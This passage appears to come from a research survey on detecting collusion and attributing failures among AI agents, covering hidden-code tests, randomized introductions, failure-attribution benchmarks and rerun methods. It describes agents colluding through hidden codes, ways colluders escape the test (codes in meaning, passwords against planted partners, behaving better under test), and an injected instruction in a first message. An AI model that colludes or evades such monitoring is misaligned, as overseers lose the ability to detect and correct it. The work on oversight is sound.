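| Shared reward and the secret code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Secret code and openly stated plans | 0.48 when they agree, 0.53 when they conflict | 9 of 10 |

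The test separated the markets with a code from those without one. The message reader flagged nearly every honest market and fewer of those with a hidden code, because the other sellers talked openly about price floors. When it read only A's messages, it flagged none of the 50 markets.

The test is also fairer to neighbours than a flag based on the interaction graph. All the sellers received A's messages, but the test gives evidence only against those that act on the hidden part. An agent that knew the code and ignored it should score near zero, although Denamganaï did not test any agents like this.

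It misses several kinds of collusion:

- **Shared incentives.** If A and B profit from high prices and never need to discuss them, there is no message to reword.
- **Open agreement.** An outsider understands "let's both charge $24" as well as B does, so the score stays near zero.
- **Codes in the meaning.** If mentioning the weather means "hold", a faithful rewording still mentions the weather.
- **Conventions in the model itself.** An outsider built on the same model would know them too.
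- **Older messages.** The test rewords only the latest one.

A positive score isn't proof of collusion either, since two honest partners may have developed their own shorthand. This was also an easy case, because the researcher invented the code, a script sent A's messages, and neither agent expected a test. The result shows that the method can catch an agent using such a code, but the test didn't measure how often agents in real markets invent one.

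### Random introductions in an open market

Most markets can't dictate who deals with whom for long, but they may be able to randomise the initial links. *Estimating Social Effects with Randomized and Observational Network Data* (Chan, Estrada and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use random initial links to identify influence in a network that people later form as they like.

Chan and colleagues used data from high schools in Hong Kong, where teachers assigned seats and students chose their own study partners. Study partners' similar grades could reflect latent homophily. But sitting next to each other made two students more likely to study together, and the seating was unrelated to hidden traits, so the seating plan can serve as an instrumental variable. Chan and colleagues found substantial positive spillovers in maths scores between study partners.

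A platform could introduce each new agent to five others at random and then let it choose its own partners. Suppose that being introduced to a careless agent leaves newcomers with 0.2 more careless regular partners on average and raises their leak rate by 1 percentage point. The simplest version of the method divides 1 by 0.2 to estimate that each careless partner raises the leak rate by 5 percentage points. The full method also uses the traits of agents two or more introductions away, and it separates the influence of partners' behaviour from that of their characteristics. It doesn't need a model of how agents choose partners, which is an advantage over most observational methods.

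It does need these assumptions:

- The introductions are unrelated to the agents' hidden traits.
- An introduction affects behaviour only through the lasting links that grow out of it.
- The introductions change who deals with whom later.
- Influence is linear, so a given change in partners' average behaviour always has the same effect.

Random introductions guarantee the first, and the platform can check the third. The second is plausible for seatmates, who probably don't learn much maths from someone they never study with. It is much less plausible for AI agents, because an attacker can hide an instruction in its first message, and the newcomer may obey it without ever dealing with the attacker again. Dividing by 0.2 would then exaggerate the effect of lasting links. A platform could avoid this by writing the introductions itself, so that no message passes between the agents until one of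 them chooses to send it.

The margins of error also depend on the assumption that agents farther apart in the network are less similar. Distant agents that share a model can violate this assumption, and the estimate will then look more precise than it is.

### Naming the agent responsible

When a team of agents fails at a task, developers want to know which agent's mistake caused the failure. Finding that agent is called *failure attribution*, and it is the closest thing to an established test of how well software can assign blame within a group.

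The usual target is the **decisive error**, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Confirming that a mistake fits this definition requires a rerun, but most methods only read the log and guess what a rerun would show. The standard benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failed runs with human labels. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on it with three recent language models. With the best model, the paper's own method, which traces how each step used earlier ones, identified the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the exact step in 52.7%. Reading the whole log at once with the same model identified the right agent in 62.5% of runs but the exact step in only 17.9%.

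The best of these methods identifies the wrong agent as the cause in more than a quarter of failures. That accuracy may be enough to justify reviewing an agent but not removing it.

Some methods barely beat trivial rules. Zhao and colleagues tested methods on 126 of these runs and found that they picked the right step between 4.8% and 45.2% of the time, compared with 11.9% for a random choice. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a reasoning model found 21.4% of the decisive steps in one part of the benchmark, and a rule that looked only at a step's position found 15.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

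#### Labels from reruns

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, labelled which agent caused a failure by rerunning the task instead of asking people. For each failed run, an analyst model that is given the right answer proposes a small correction to the first step, and the system reruns everything after it. If the run still fails, the analyst corrects the second step instead, and so on until a correction works. The agent that took that step is labelled as the cause. They also took successful runs, corrupted one step in each and kept the runs that then failed. Together, these methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, which they used to train a small model to assign blame from the log alone.

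The weakness of this test is that a strong enough hint from the analyst early on might rescue a run whose real mistake came later, and an innocent agent upstream would then be blamed. *Causal Agent Replay* avoids this by having the original agent redo the step without help. That creates a different problem, because the later steps are also rerun and may go right this time, so redoing a harmless early step can seem to fix the run. The tool therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a fresh attempt still makes a clear difference.

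*Who&When Pro* uses corruption on a larger scale. Each of its 12,326 failed runs is identical to a successful run up to the point where one error was inserted. Deng and colleagues' method did better here, naming the right agent in 85.4% of the runs where that question applied and the right step in 80.3%. But inserted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that looked at each step's reasoning in isolation. It found the inserted error in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the benchmark's agent systems.

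They also found a case of guilt by association in the scoring itself. A measure that gives partial credit can make blaming everyone look more accurate than it is. On a benchmark called Aegis, a rule that blames every agent in the conversation scored 49.2% on a common measure of this kind, about the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When they required exactly the right set of agents, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

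#### Where the chance of success falls

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked which steps were to blame for a coding agent's failures by restarting it from many points in its failed runs and recording how often it then succeeded. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time when restarted after step 12 but only 20% after step 13, it lost most of its chance of success at step 13.

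They did this for 47 failed runs and asked four language models, including GPT-6 Astra, to mark the first mistake in each. In 66% of cases, the chance of success didn't fall at the marked step. The models picked the step with the largest fall in only 7 of 188 answers. Restarting the agent at the point chosen from the measurements raised its expected success from 44% to 57%, but restarting at a step chosen by a model didn't help.

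Some of this disagreement arises because the models were asked to find the first mistake, which may be one the agent would usually recover from. But the models also often disagreed with each other. The two GPT-6 models gave nearly identical answers, but the next most similar pair chose the same step in only 21 of 57 runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead compared six models' answers with human labels. The best model found the first mistake in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs.

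Shen and colleagues studied one agent at a time, but an operator could apply the method to a team by measuring the chance of success before and after each agent's turn. If an agent's turns never lower that chance, this is good evidence that the agent is not at fault, whoever its neighbours are.

### How many reruns, and of what

Language models can give different outputs each time, so a single rerun proves very little. The number of reruns needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the leak rate from 40% to 20%, the operator needs about 80 reruns with the message and 80 without. A fall from 40% to 30% takes about 350 of each, and a fall from 40% to 38% takes about 9,300. The operator usually doesn't need to detect an effect as small as the last one, because it wouldn't justify isolating A.

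Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 reruns per failed run to find where the chance of success fell. At that rate, most operators could not test every agent in a large network. In the running example, flagging every agent with a bad contact produced about 93 suspects. Rerunning each suspect 100 times with the contact's messages and 100 times without them would take 18,600 reruns, while ten of each would take 1,860 and still reveal the strongest effects. Reading the logs first takes even fewer resources, and many suspects will turn out to have done nothing that needs explaining.

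Reruns also have to restore the full state of the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states of a test system whose tools failed at random, with a fixed script in place of the language model. Five copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Saving that position removed every difference. None of the differences changed the final grade, so comparing only final grades would have missed them.

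The operator should rerun the agent with nothing changed and compare the reruns with the original and with each other. Some runs will fail this check. Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 70 of 94 and dropped the rest. If the model is behind a vendor's interface, exact reproduction may be impossible even at the setting meant to remove randomness, in which case the operator has to compare rates over many reruns.

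### Payments, tests and other people's agents

The operator can't let an agent send money or delete files again in each of a hundred reruns, so the operator has to replace those tools with imitations, as *Causal Agent Replay* does. An imitation may not respond as the real tool did. For example, if the imitation bank always approves a transfer, the reruns won't show what B does after a refusal.

Suppose A told B to delete a backup and B did. If the operator removes A's message but leaves the backup deleted, B is in a situation that could never have occurred, so the operator has to go back to before the deletion. Agents also influence each other through shared work, and editing messages alone would miss that effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each started from a correct code base, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier fixes.

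Agents may also behave better if they can tell that they are in a test. A rerun from saved inputs offers few clues, since the agent sees exactly what it saw the first time until the operator's change. Live tests with planted partners are easier to recognise, and colluders could defeat them by requiring a password from each other. Operators can check whether reruns are reliable by rerunning a random sample of ordinary tasks unchanged. If agents misbehave in 3% of the live tasks and never in the reruns, the reruns don't reflect how they behave in live tasks. The sample has to include tasks without misconduct, because if operators picked only tasks with a leak, the live rate would be 100% however rarely agents leak.

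Rerunning an agent with different neighbours requires its operator's cooperation. An outsider can send the agent test messages but can't reset it, so the agent remembers the first test during the second. In a dispute between two companies, each could rerun its own agent and share the results, though each would have an incentive to share only favourable ones. A market platform can still randomise which agents it introduces to each other, because that requires access only to the links between them.

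However, the platform shouldn't deliberately introduce honest agents to known thieves, because the honest agents' owners would bear the losses. It can instead use a harmless stand-in for the misconduct, such as a planted agent that asks for a fake password.

An operator can rerun an agent only if it has kept the agent's inputs, which may include customers' emails, medical details and messages from other companies. Deleting the inputs after a week protects privacy, but the operator then can't rerun an agent that is accused a month later. A reasonable compromise is to delete most inputs on schedule but keep a flagged agent's inputs until someone has reviewed the flag, with access limited to the reviewers.
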